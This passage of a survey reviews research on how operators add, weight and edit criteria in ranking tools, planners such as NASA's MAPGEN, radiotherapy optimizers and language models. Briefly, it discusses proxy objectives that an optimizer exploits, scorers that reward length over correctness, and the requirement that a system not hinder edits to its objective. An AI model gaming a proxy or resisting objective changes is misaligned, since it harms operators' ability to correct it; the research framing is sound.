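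People often fail to think of criteria that they later call important. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list every objective relevant to choosing a business school, a decision the students had already made, and then showed them a master list of 28 objectives. On average, the 62 students who completed the task properly ticked 7.6 objectives that they had not thought of and 6.0 that they had. Some of those ticks may mean little, since ticking a box is easy. But the students also ranked the objectives, and 71 percent had missed at least one of their top five, including one in ten who had missed the most important one.

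Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tested several ways to help people list more objectives. People listed more, of the same quality, when the researchers gave them category names to think about. Challenging people to do better and warning them that important objectives were missing also helped. Showing them sample objectives helped less.

An operator who dislikes a recommendation must also determine whether a criterion is missing or an existing one has the wrong weight. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) give the example of a request to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The AI system considers colour, lettering and imagery, and produces bright cartoons, but the person wanted less text and bolder shapes. If the person replies "make it less childish", the system may tone down the cartoons without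 reducing the text. Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system display the attributes it is considering, so that the person can see that text density is missing and add it. They support the proposal with worked examples rather than an experiment.

### What an incomplete objective can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a powerful optimizer whose objective omits some of what its operator cares about. The operator cares about L attributes of the world. Utility, U, measures how good an outcome is for the operator and rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The operator gives the system a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for U that covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The system then changes the world step by step to maximize the proxy.

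If this process settles, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the system could lower it further, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

The main theorem shows that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy drives utility below any level the operator names, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. It assumes, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes the outcome either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when utility and resource use are each a sum over the separate attributes, every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resource falls toward zero.

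Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy that the system optimizes. Diversity is hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. This limit represents users' finite attention and screen space.

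The table shows a simplified version in which every floor is zero, the feed starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), and the system treats the two attributes in the proxy alike and the two omitted attributes alike.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
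| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system first uses up spare capacity, then takes resources from diversity and well-being. Utility peaks at 20 and drops below its starting value once revenue and engagement pass about 6.7 each. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by 0.14 and lowering utility by 1.86. Designers who watched only the proxy would see improvement throughout.

Utility stops at 14.1 because no attribute can go below zero. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the main theorem shows only that optimizing a proxy would be ruinous if these lower limits were low enough, which they may not be in a given case. In Neth's example with two attributes, optimizing only one of them raises total utility from 4 to about 4.25 when both start at 2, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 when both start at 3. Neth also points out that the theorem's condition excludes every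 utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can do harm under those functions too.

Neth proposes a simpler test. Fully optimizing the proxy does harm if an omitted attribute falling to its minimum would leave things worse than they are now, whatever the system gained elsewhere. All four attributes of the simplified feed meet this test, because the feed starts at a utility of 18 and cannot exceed 17.3 with any one of them at zero.

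If the designers add diversity to the proxy in the same example, the feed ends at 17.3 instead of 14.1. That is a large improvement, but they would still have done better to leave the feed as it was, because well-being alone now falls to zero.

Adding the fourth attribute solves the problem only if the weights are about right. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that reward every attribute the operator cares about but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that at least one such objective leads to the Pareto-optimal outcome the operator likes least. In their example, a restaurant's AI agent optimizes for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Similarly, if the feed's proxy covers all four attributes but weights ad revenue ten times as heavily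 as each of the others, utility ends at 12.8, lower than when diversity and well-being were missing. Cross and colleagues show only that such objectives exist, and how often an operator would arrive at one is an open question.

These models describe systems that keep reshaping the world, but many recommendation tools only choose from a list. A tool that chooses among three shelters cannot reduce the number of beds below 40, so if its criteria omit beds, the agency loses at most the difference between the best shelter and the one it gets. A longer and more varied list is riskier because it is more likely to contain an option that does very well on the listed criteria and terribly on the missing one.

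### Switching to the most sensitive attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep changing the proxy. To decide which attributes it should cover, they define the sensitivity of attribute i:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the level of the attribute, and C measures how much of the available resources the outcome uses. Sensitivity is the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses.

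In the feed example, a small increase in any attribute adds the same amount to utility, but it uses more resources the higher the attribute already is. The sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so it is highest for the lowest attributes. It starts at 0.167 for revenue and engagement, and at 0.083 for diversity and well-being.

If the proxy consists of the J most sensitive attributes, then any small enough move that raises the proxy also raises utility, because resources taken from an omitted attribute do more good in the attributes that receive them. At the start of the feed example, shifting a small unit of resources from diversity to revenue loses 0.083 and gains 0.167. The designers therefore picked the right proxy at first but were wrong to keep it. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, so shifting resources brings no further gain. Designers who checked a little late, when revenue and engagement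 had reached 6, would find diversity and well-being more sensitive, at 0.134 against 0.083, and should put those two in the proxy instead.

The guarantee no longer holds once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which can happen before utility reaches its maximum. Suppose the first three attributes of the feed are each at 4 and well-being is at 7.21, for a utility of 19.21. The proxy can include only two attributes, but three are tied for most sensitive. The system may then raise two of them at the expense of the third, and this trade does not increase utility.

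For such cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell pair the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one and hold the others constant. They prove that repeating this leads to the best attainable outcome. The example takes three edits. The first trades well-being for revenue, which brings both to 5.83 and utility to 19.66. The second trades revenue for engagement, which brings both to 5 and utility to 19.83. The third trades well-being for diversity, which brings utility to 20.

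### Conditions for the guarantee

The optimizer must be efficient, meaning that whenever it lowers an omitted attribute, it puts all the freed resources into the proxy. A wasteful optimizer could destroy most of the feed's diversity for a little revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the operator cannot rule out such waste, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch the system off immediately.

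The feed also has to change slowly compared with the edits. If it could reach its final state between edits, each switch would move it from (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07) or back, and utility would be 14.1 every time.

Probably the hardest condition to meet is that the operator must know which attributes are most sensitive. A reviewer of the paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS pointed out that calculating sensitivities requires the true utility function, and an operator who had that function could give it to the system directly. Neth adds that the operator must be able to measure every attribute, since any of them may have to go into the proxy, even though operators usually use a proxy because some attributes are hard to measure. A partial reply is that the operator only needs to rank the attributes by sensitivity to choose among them. Designers may notice that diversity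 has become scarce and revenue plentiful without quantifying either, but they still need some measure of diversity before the system can optimize it.

Pairing attributes also requires the system to hold everything else constant, which the same reviewer thought was often undesirable. For instance, if the proxy doesn't include the height of a growing tree, the system has to keep cutting the tree back.

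Finally, the operator must remain able to edit the system's objective, so the system must not hinder such changes. The reviewer noted that even when all the conditions hold, the proofs show only that regular editing is enough to prevent the loss, not that it is necessary.

Neth suggests a less demanding procedure, in which the operator needs to know only whether utility is rising or falling. The operator runs the best proxy available, stops as soon as things seem to be getting worse, and then looks for a better one. This does not guarantee any gain, because utility may fall from the first step. The harm may also take a long time to appear, or have a cause unrelated to the system.

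### A system that looks for missing criteria

*CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches customer reviews for criteria its user has overlooked. The user states a goal, such as choosing printers for a team that works from home. A language model, GPT-5.2, drafts four to six main criteria with two to four sub-criteria each and compares them in pairs, as in the analytic hierarchy process. The program cuts the reviews into snippets and groups those with similar meanings. The model then judges how relevant each group is to each criterion.

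Snippets of customers' writing that fit no criterion appear in grey on a map. When the user circles a grey area, the model summarizes those snippets and proposes two or three new criteria. If the user accepts one, the model compares it with the neighbouring criteria, and the program recalculates the weights.

In the first case study, a company's head of procurement chose among 14 printers. The model drafted 15 sub-criteria, which covered 59.1 percent of the snippets. The user circled 158 uncovered snippets and found that most were about clogged or broken print heads, which were missing from both the stated goal and the draft. Once the user added "Printhead Reliability", the printer in second place moved to first. A cluster of complaints about paper jams led to another criterion. After 13 rounds and five added criteria, coverage had reached 68.3 percent and the top three printers had stopped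 changing places.

Coverage is only a rough guide to whether a list of criteria is complete. Many reviews contain anecdotes or remarks about delivery that have no bearing on the choice, so 100 percent coverage is neither attainable nor desirable. A rare complaint can also decide one buyer's choice while hardly changing the coverage figure.

The second case study, on hotels in Paris for a business trip, shows a related problem. Four of the criteria the model drafted, including in-room workspace and distance to meetings, matched no reviews, and the user deleted them. Wu and colleagues call such criteria hallucinated, but all four are reasonable concerns for business travellers, and guests on holiday would have little reason to mention them. The criteria can be important even though the reviews lacked the data to score them. Some of that data is available elsewhere, since the distance to meetings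 is easy to find on a map.

CritLens also corrects the language model's pairwise comparisons when they contradict one another. Wu and colleagues had the model generate 117 comparison matrices for 20 decisions, and only 67 (57.3 percent) met the usual consistency limit. All 117 met it after automatic repair. The researchers did not test whether the repaired comparisons matched any person's priorities.

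The program runs the same repair when the user drags a weight. It allows only whole numbers on the 1-to-9 scale and their reciprocals, which users can read more easily than decimals. It calculates the ratios between the requested weights, finds the nearest allowed comparisons that are consistent, and derives the final weights from those, so the final weights can differ from the request. If the shelter agency were weighing only time and cost and dragged time to 0.70, the ratio of time to cost would be 2.33. The nearest allowed ratio is 2, which would give time a weight of 0.67 and leave shelters A and B tied.

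There is little evidence that CritLens helps people. The users in both case studies had advised on its design. In a separate study, eight students used it for about 35 minutes each and rated it on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged 4.75 on one of the questions about adjusting weights, but only 3.38 on one about discovering criteria, because the keywords on the map were hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues did not compare CritLens with another tool or check whether anyone made a better choice with it. However, the case studies show that a language model's first draft can miss a criterion that changes the ranking.

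### Measuring a new criterion

A new criterion affects the ranking through the scores it gives each option, so a bad measure can do more harm than leaving the criterion out. CritLens scores a printer on printhead reliability by averaging the star ratings of the reviews that mention print heads. Those ratings cover the whole printer, so a customer who gives five stars but mentions that the print head clogs every month contributes a 5 to the average.

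Wu and colleagues defend this shortcut by arguing that ratings vary little among snippets on the same topic and that users can inspect the ratings behind each score. They also suggest having a language model rate each snippet on the criterion itself, as some feed controls do with posts. That would be a better measure, although the model could also make mistakes.

Some measures reflect how carefully people keep records. Suppose the agency adds safety to its list and measures it by the number of incidents each shelter reported last year. Shelter B logs every minor quarrel and reports 10, A logs only serious incidents and reports 4, and C keeps no log and reports none. With time, cost and safety weighted equally, A scores 0.53, B 0.50 and C 0.42. The agency wanted a safer shelter, but the new criterion changed the recommendation from B to A because B keeps better records.

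*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives similar examples from the scoring of AI output, such as a scorer that rewards length without adequately checking correctness, and a software check that ignores how much computing a program uses. The fault matters even if nobody trains a model on the score, because a system that picks the highest-scoring answer from a batch will still tend to pick a long one.

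*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also explains that a measure may correlate with the real goal across ordinary cases and still fail to improve it when a system maximizes the measure. Operators should therefore test a measure on the kind of options the system will pick when using it. For example, the agency should visit the shelters that rank highest after it adds safety, since a close match between the measure and actual safety across last year's shelters would not show whether the new top-ranked shelter keeps poor records.

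Even with good data, an operator may give a criterion the wrong role. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) had 43 people work with models that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. The models' rules took the form of flowcharts. One group could only read the rules, a second could rewrite them using a fixed list of four or five attributes per task, and a third could also ask an AI system to improve their rewrites. The researchers gave everyone a guideline rule that fitted one part of the data and trained the models on a different part.

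| What participants could do | Accuracy on the model's original data | Accuracy on the guideline's data |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edit them by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edit them with AI help | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Editing moved the models closer to what participants had learned from the guideline and further from the original data. The interface's overall effect on the guideline's data was not statistically significant, although the gaps are large. Which column matters to an operator depends on which data future cases will resemble. The loss in the first column may be worth accepting if the operator knows about a change that the old data do not reflect, but otherwise the edit has made the model worse.

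The AI help could also remove a criterion the user had added. One participant complained that it had dropped the bathrooms and bedrooms from a rule for predicting house prices. The interface had sliders for how close the improved rules stayed to the user's own, and another participant set them high to make the system keep an attribute.

### Counting the same thing twice

A new criterion may overlap with one already on the list. Suppose the agency weights travel time and cost equally, then adds distance, and each shelter scores the same on distance as on travel time. If the system weights all criteria equally, as many do by default, the journey's share of the total weight rises from half to two-thirds. Adding the fuel used on the journey raises it to three-quarters.

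| Criteria, equally weighted | Weight on the journey | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, cost | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Time, distance, cost | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Time, distance, fuel, cost | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

One duplicate produces a tie, and two make A win, although nobody at the agency decided that the journey should matter more. Splitting a criterion can lead people to give its parts too much weight, but here the formula alone shifts the weight.

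Arranging criteria in a tree gives some protection against double counting. If the agency puts time, distance and fuel under a single heading, "journey", and gives that heading half the weight, the three share that half and B still wins by 0.75 to 0.50. CritLens arranges its criteria this way and checks proposed criteria against the existing ones. The protection depends on where the new criterion goes. The draft for the printers already contained "Operating Costs", and the user later added "Ink/Toner Operating Cost". The addition would only divide the weight on running costs if it went under the existing heading, but would increase that weight if it went anywhere else in the tree.

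CritLens's star ratings make criteria overlap however the tree is arranged. Every sub-criterion draws on customers' opinions of the whole product, so each one added partly counts general satisfaction again. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes independent criteria and that some criteria, such as noise and sleep quality in a hotel, are not independent. They point to the analytic network process, a more complex method that allows for such dependencies.

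Bond and colleagues distinguish fundamental objectives, which matter for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter because they help to achieve something else. If a guest minds noise only because it spoils sleep, a list with both noise and sleep quality counts sleep twice. The classification depends on the person. One student may want knowledge only for a higher salary, while another values it for itself. An operator can test a proposed criterion by holding the existing one fixed. For example, if two shelters take equally long to reach and the agency doesn't care which is farther away, distance should stay off the list.

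Two criteria can have correlated scores without overlapping. Shelters with more beds may usually cost more, but the agency has separate reasons to want beds and to save money. Many criteria overlap only partly. Distance may matter a little apart from travel time, because some people will have to walk when the buses stop running. The agency can then keep both criteria, provided it first decides how much the journey should count in total and divides that weight between them. If the total stays at one half, time might get 0.4 and distance 0.1, and B remains the recommendation.

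## Editing the goals of a planner and seeing the trade-offs

A planning program has to build each option out of separate actions, such as the stops on a delivery round, whereas the shelters in the earlier examples exist before anyone ranks them. These actions share limited time, fuel and other resources, so one new goal can force changes throughout the plan. In mixed-initiative planning, a person adds or drops goals and constraints, the program repairs the plan or computes a new one, and the person inspects the result and edits again. To edit well, the person needs to know what they would have to give up for each change.

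### Planning a day on Mars

NASA used mixed-initiative planning to run Spirit and Opportunity, the rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. Every day, scientists requested more observations than a rover could make, so that none of its capacity would be wasted. An operator then used a program called MAPGEN to turn the requests into a plan for the next Martian day. The cycle, from analysing the latest data to sending the commands, had to fit into 19.5 hours. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how the program worked and where it fell short.

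Some constraints were permanent safety rules, such as not moving the arm during a drive. The team could add others for the day, such as keeping several atmospheric measurements at least 30 minutes apart. In a typical cycle, the operator picked a few requests and told MAPGEN to insert them into the plan. The program added any supporting activities they needed and searched for times that satisfied every constraint. A request's priority determined how much effort the program spent trying to fit it in before leaving it out. The operator could then drag an activity to another time. MAPGEN let it move only as far as the constraints permitted, and shifted other activities to keep the plan valid.

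Usually, many schedules satisfied the constraints, and MAPGEN displayed the one closest to the schedule before the edit. Suppose the rover had to stand still for a photograph, and the operator moved the photograph from 10:00 to 11:00, when a drive was due to start. MAPGEN would delay the drive and, if possible, keep the afternoon's measurements at their original times, even if rearranging the whole schedule would have made room for another observation.

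MAPGEN also had a command to plan everything at once. Operators rarely used it, although its plans came close to the maximum number of observations. They had to explain and defend each plan at a meeting of scientists and mission specialists, and a plan built in one go was too hard to analyse in the time available. The number of observations was also only a proxy objective, and the automatic plans often did worse on things scientists cared about but nobody had managed to encode, such as which cuts would hurt least. Adding a few requests at a time produced a similar plan that operators understood better. It also gave them a complete plan to fall back on at almost any moment.

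Because MAPGEN built on earlier choices, it had already fixed the order of some activities when the operator added the next request, and that request might not fit. The program could list a minimal set of conflicting constraints, but the list sometimes ran to hundreds of entries, and only the developers used it when building plans. Bresina and colleagues later found that they could shorten such lists about tenfold by merging chains of related constraints. They call the need for better explanations the clearest lesson of the project.

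Operators also had few ways to express a mild preference. They could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not ask for one as close to noon as possible. They had to tighten and relax hard constraints by hand until the plan looked right, which took too long. Despite these faults, NASA was still using MAPGEN every day more than two years into the mission, according to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*.

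### Why a goal is missing from the plan

The rover operators wanted to know, among other things, what they would have to drop to fit in another image. Later programs answer such questions by finding minimal conflicts. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable.

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) gives an example with two trucks that deliver packages and have three units of fuel each. Suppose the user wants to deliver package 4 to the post office, keep the red truck off the road between the café and the packing station, and carry packages 0 and 2 in the same truck. The program finds two minimal conflicts. Keeping the red truck off the road conflicts with delivering package 4 and, separately, with carrying packages 0 and 2 together. If the user asks why the red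 truck uses that road, the answer is that avoiding it would mean giving up both other goals.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) also compute the possible fixes. A fix must remove at least one goal from every conflict without removing any goal needlessly. Here the user can either let the red truck use the road or give up the other two goals.

Some conflicts involve three or more goals. In the same example, three of the goals are to deliver package 2 to the blue house, deliver package 4 to the packing station, and carry packages 2 and 3 together. The trucks can achieve any two of these but not all three, so a user who checked the goals only in pairs would miss the conflict.

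This method requires no weights. The program shows what users would have to give up on other goals to achieve each one, and users decide which they would rather have. That suits people who form their preferences as they work. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes an interface that lets users start from their own proposal. If the proposed actions cannot all fit into one plan, the program offers the largest combinations that can. In the paper's firefighting example, one such combination deploys the big engines and has the fire chief address the media.

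*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explaining conflicts between goals helps people plan. The researchers collected 100 runs on each of three tasks, and in half of the runs the participant could ask why a plan missed a goal. They gave each goal a fixed value and paid participants a bonus for plans with a high total. Over 30 minutes, the average score was higher on every task when people could ask questions, but the difference was not always statistically significant.

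| Task | Minimal conflicts | Significant advantage from explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Organizing a family's afternoon | 25 | Yes, throughout |
| Delivering packages | 37 | Yes, from 15 minutes on |
| Running a Mars rover | 102 | No |

Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded people who could ask questions but never did, and had no way to exclude equally passive people from the other group. The researchers also set the value of every goal, so the study shows only that explanations can help people find a good plan for given priorities, which a program could have done alone. It did not test whether explanations help people work out their own priorities.

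Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether a language model makes the explanations more useful. They asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon, with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts between them. One group chose from a fixed set of questions and read answers built from templates. The other group could type questions freely or pick from suggestions. The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated this group's questions for the program that finds conflicts, then put the program's answers into everyday language. The plans scored an average of 20.8 out of 27 with the language model and 20.5 without it, which is not a significant difference. However, people who used the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful.

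When there are hundreds of conflicts, a program also has to choose which to show. In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), 39 people compared explanations of why a planner could not follow a piece of advice, and 95 percent preferred a concise one to a list of failed possibilities. They were judging a sample dialogue between two other people, so their preference does not show that they understood the concise version better.

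### Checking a planner's weights against one's own

A plan either achieves a goal or misses it, but time and risk vary by degree, so a planner needs weights to trade them off. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a way to explain what those weights imply. For each criterion, the program looks for a Pareto-optimal alternative that does better on it than the recommended plan. The explanation lists the alternative's gains and losses, and states that the planner rejected it because the gains were not worth the losses.

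In one example, a robot crossing a building tries to limit travel time, collisions and the disturbance it causes. An alternative to its chosen route would be five minutes shorter but would add 0.4 expected collisions. Suppose both routes cause the same disturbance and the user values time at $1 per second. Five minutes are then worth $300, so the robot's choice suits this user only if they value avoiding a collision at more than $750.

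Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 99 people, who judged three routes each. Every participant received a set of priorities, expressed as a dollar cost for each unit of time, collisions and disturbance. The robot had planned its route with the same priorities in half of the scenarios and with different ones in the other half. Participants had to decide whether the route was the best available for their assigned priorities. Everyone saw the route and its results on the three criteria, and 50 also saw an explanation with one to three alternatives.

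Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, but accuracy rose by a smaller factor. The study's regression estimates imply the following accuracy for a typical participant and question.

| Robot's priorities | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance at recognizing a route that did not suit their priorities. They were about as confident in these cases as when the route matched their priorities. An operator in that position would see no reason to edit the weights.

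The study doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of just seeing alternatives. The participants could use a calculator, and those with explanations could add up the cost of each alternative. Participants also had exact priorities to apply, which few people have in real decisions.

### Inferring weights from a counterproposal

An operator who dislikes a plan may know what they would do instead without knowing which weight to change. Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, infer the weights from the counterproposal. Their program searches for the smallest total change in its own weights that would make the operator's action at least as good as the one it chose:

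minimize Σ |uᵢ − wᵢ|, subject to Q(operator's action) ≥ Q(program's action)

Here wᵢ is the program's weight on criterion i, and uᵢ is its estimate of the operator's weight, which cannot be negative. Q is the long-run value of an action, calculated with the estimated weights.

In the shelter example, the system recommends B at equal weights. Suppose the agency proposes A instead. The smallest change in the weights that makes A score as well as B is to cut the weight on cost from 0.5 to 0.25. The system could then report that the agency seems to care about cost half as much as the original weights implied. When the new weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the weight on time is 2/3, the same flip point as before.

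Kraske and colleagues use the example of a company with two repairers and three customers whose heating or cooling has failed. A long delay costs the company twice as much at location 1 as at either of the others. The program sends both repairers to location 1, and the user proposes sending one of them to location 2. Their method estimates that the user weights location 1 about 68 percent as heavily as the program does, and it hardly changes the other weights. The program can then remind the user that delays at location 1 cost more. If the user already knew that and still disagrees, the operator could change the program's weight instead. Kraske and colleagues mention this use but do not develop it.

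A single proposal reveals little about a user's weights. An agency that proposes A may give time a weight of 0.7 or 0.95, and the method returns 2/3 in both cases because it stops at the nearest weights that fit. The method also assumes that the user and the program disagree only about weights. If the agency prefers A because it has heard that the road to B is closed, the method will still attribute the disagreement to the weight on cost. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can be far from the user's true weights, and they have not tested the method with users.

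### Sliders for radiotherapy

Radiotherapy planners have to deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the organs around it. Conventionally, they set objectives, run an optimizer, inspect the plan, and repeat the process if they dislike the balance. *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013) reviews several methods, including Pareto navigation, which avoids most of these repeated runs. The software computes Pareto-optimal plans in advance, each with a different balance between the objectives. When the user moves sliders, the software blends the stored plans and immediately shows the resulting doses.

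In *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025) used the method to make new plans for ten patients with throat cancer, aiming to spare the muscles used in swallowing. For N objectives, their software computes 3N + 1 plans, so their 15 objectives required 46 plans. Each objective has a slider, and moving one changes the range available on the others. The planner can also lock a result, which makes it a hard constraint for the rest of the session.

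The planner first locked the dose limits for the spinal cord and brainstem, along with coverage of the two target areas that needed the most radiation. The next step was to lower the dose to the swallowing muscles, if necessary by giving up some coverage of a third area, which receives a lower dose as a precaution. The salivary glands and other organs came last.

The new plans reduced the mean dose to the lower swallowing muscles by 3.4 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) compared with the patients' original plans, and to the upper and middle ones by 2.0 gray. The larynx received 3.9 gray less. In return, the dose was less even across the target areas, and three of the ten new plans narrowly missed the coverage goal for the precautionary area, which all the original plans had met. The benefit to patients may be modest, since an earlier trial that reported better swallowing had cut the doses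 to these muscles by 21.4 and 7.5 gray. The new plans also started from the original ones, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra round of optimization.

The sliders did not always show accurately what was possible. The treatment machine may be unable to deliver a blend of stored plans exactly, so the software has to convert the blend into a deliverable plan. This conversion changed mean doses by up to 0.7 gray and maximum doses by up to 1.8 gray. For one patient, the change pushed the spinal cord dose over its limit, and the planner had to make another plan.

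Howard and colleagues also generated the collection of plans ten times for one patient, with identical settings. The dose limit for the upper and middle swallowing muscles was achievable in seven runs but not in the other three, where a planner would have wrongly concluded that no acceptable plan could meet it. The results probably varied because the optimizer makes some random choices. The variation undermines one of the method's main attractions, which is that it should show planners what they can achieve.

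Evidence that navigation saves time goes back more than a decade. Craft, Hong and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Planning Time and Plan Quality through Multicriteria Optimization for Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy*, tested it on ten patients with brain or pancreatic cancer and reported gains in speed and quality. In a 2024 study of stomach cancer, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, planners' median working time per plan fell from 90.8 minutes to 37.3. Howard and colleagues needed an average of 27 minutes to navigate and 40 minutes in all, including computing the stored plans. They consider that too long to be feasible for every patient at their centre.

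Physicians have also preferred the results. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, two oncologists compared old and new plans for nine patients without knowing which was which, and both rated all nine new plans superior. But the old and new plans came from different companies' software, so navigation may not account for the whole difference.

The choice of plan also depends on who moves the sliders. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017), physicians navigated plans for 22 patients with brain tumours or prostate cancer. Howard and colleagues cite this study and a later one as evidence that oncologists will give up more target coverage to spare the rectum than physicists and other planning staff will. They also cite a study in which oncologists agreed about plan quality no more with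 one another than with physicists. A hospital that lets physicians move the sliders may therefore get different plans from different physicians.

More recent work has reduced the waiting time. For radiosurgery, which uses narrowly focused beams, *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans* (2026) reports computing 441 plans in under two minutes, enough for every combination of positions on two 21-position sliders. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (2026) describes software that leaves clinicians with less to adjust. It generates the Pareto-optimal plans for prostate and pelvic treatment and automatically turns them into a finished plan. In a small sample, the finished plans were at least comparable to manual ones, and most needed only minor changes by hand.

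### How many strategies to show

A system can also vary how many recommendations it shows at once. *Towards the design of user-centric strategy recommendation systems for collaborative Human–AI tasks* (Dodeja, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2024) studied this with the board game Risk, in which players use armies to conquer territory. Sixty people answered three questions about how they would play, and their answers determined which of eight strategies suited them best. One group saw only that strategy. Other groups saw three similar strategies, three that included an opposing one, or all eight.

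The number and variety of strategies did not significantly affect how well people thought the recommendations matched their own approach. People found a single strategy easier to use than three similar ones. Those who perceived a closer match also rated the system as more usable and more intelligent, but each person gave all these ratings in one session, so a generally good impression of the system could explain the link.

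Nobody in the study edited a goal or a weight, so the study provides no evidence about whether editing brings recommendations closer to what people want. Participants also did not play the game with the recommended strategies, although they could watch a simulated player use each one for two turns.

People may also misjudge whether a strategy matches their goals. In an early trial, three people rated both the strategy that matched their answers and one that differed from it on at least five of six goals. They gave the matching strategy 6.33 on a seven-point scale and the nearly opposite one 5.42. In the next trial, with five people, the nearly opposite strategy scored higher. The researchers then recruited people who had played strategy games and asked them to explain their answers before they saw any recommendation. Among 15 such people, the matching strategy scored higher, 5.18 to 3.93.

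## Adjusting the criteria of a language model

A ranking tool or a planner stores each weight as a number, so an operator who edits it knows which calculation has changed. A language model has no such number for caution or brevity. Its tendencies come from billions of parameters that training adjusted together, so an operator who wants more caution has to get it indirectly. The simplest way is to add an instruction, which the model must interpret. Developers can also train a model to respond to weights, mix several models, or alter a model's calculations while it writes.

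### Written instructions

An instruction such as "make this slightly more formal" requires no training and works for any criterion the operator can put into words. But it is hard to specify how much the criterion should change the output. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, told a small model from Meta's Llama family to emphasize one of four values, such as social justice, when it answered questions about climate change. The strength of the effect varied by a factor of two across natural phrasings of the same instruction.

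Writing the weights as percentages doesn't solve this by itself. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) began prompts to LLaMA-2-7B with phrases such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", but changing the percentages barely changed the responses. That model dates from 2023, and current models probably follow such prompts better. After the researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B on such prompts, its responses covered a range four to five times as wide, even for a pair of criteria it hadn't been trained on.

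Some users would like other controls. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers kept diaries of language model responses that did not fit the situation, then designed remedies in workshops. Their proposals included sliders and maps, and some considered not using the model a remedy. Arzberger and colleagues argue that text is a poor medium for values, which people often act on without being able to state. But the workshops supplied pictures of sliders and other interface elements for inspiration, so the proposals are weak evidence of what users would ask for unprompted.

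### Training a model to respond to weights

Developers commonly refine a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a separate program called a reward model scores each one on a criterion such as helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When there are several criteria, the score is usually a weighted sum of the rewards. Developers can change the priorities by retraining the model with new weights, but this is slow. Lee and colleagues needed about 102 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train 11 models, one for each setting from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

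The MAESTRO method trains a single model that accepts any set of weights on its criteria. At each training step, the program draws a set of weights, say 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, and writes them at the start of the prompt. The model responds, the reward models score the response, and the program combines the scores using the same weights. The model gradually learns to make a different trade-off for each set of weights, so an operator can later change the trade-off by editing the weights in the prompt.

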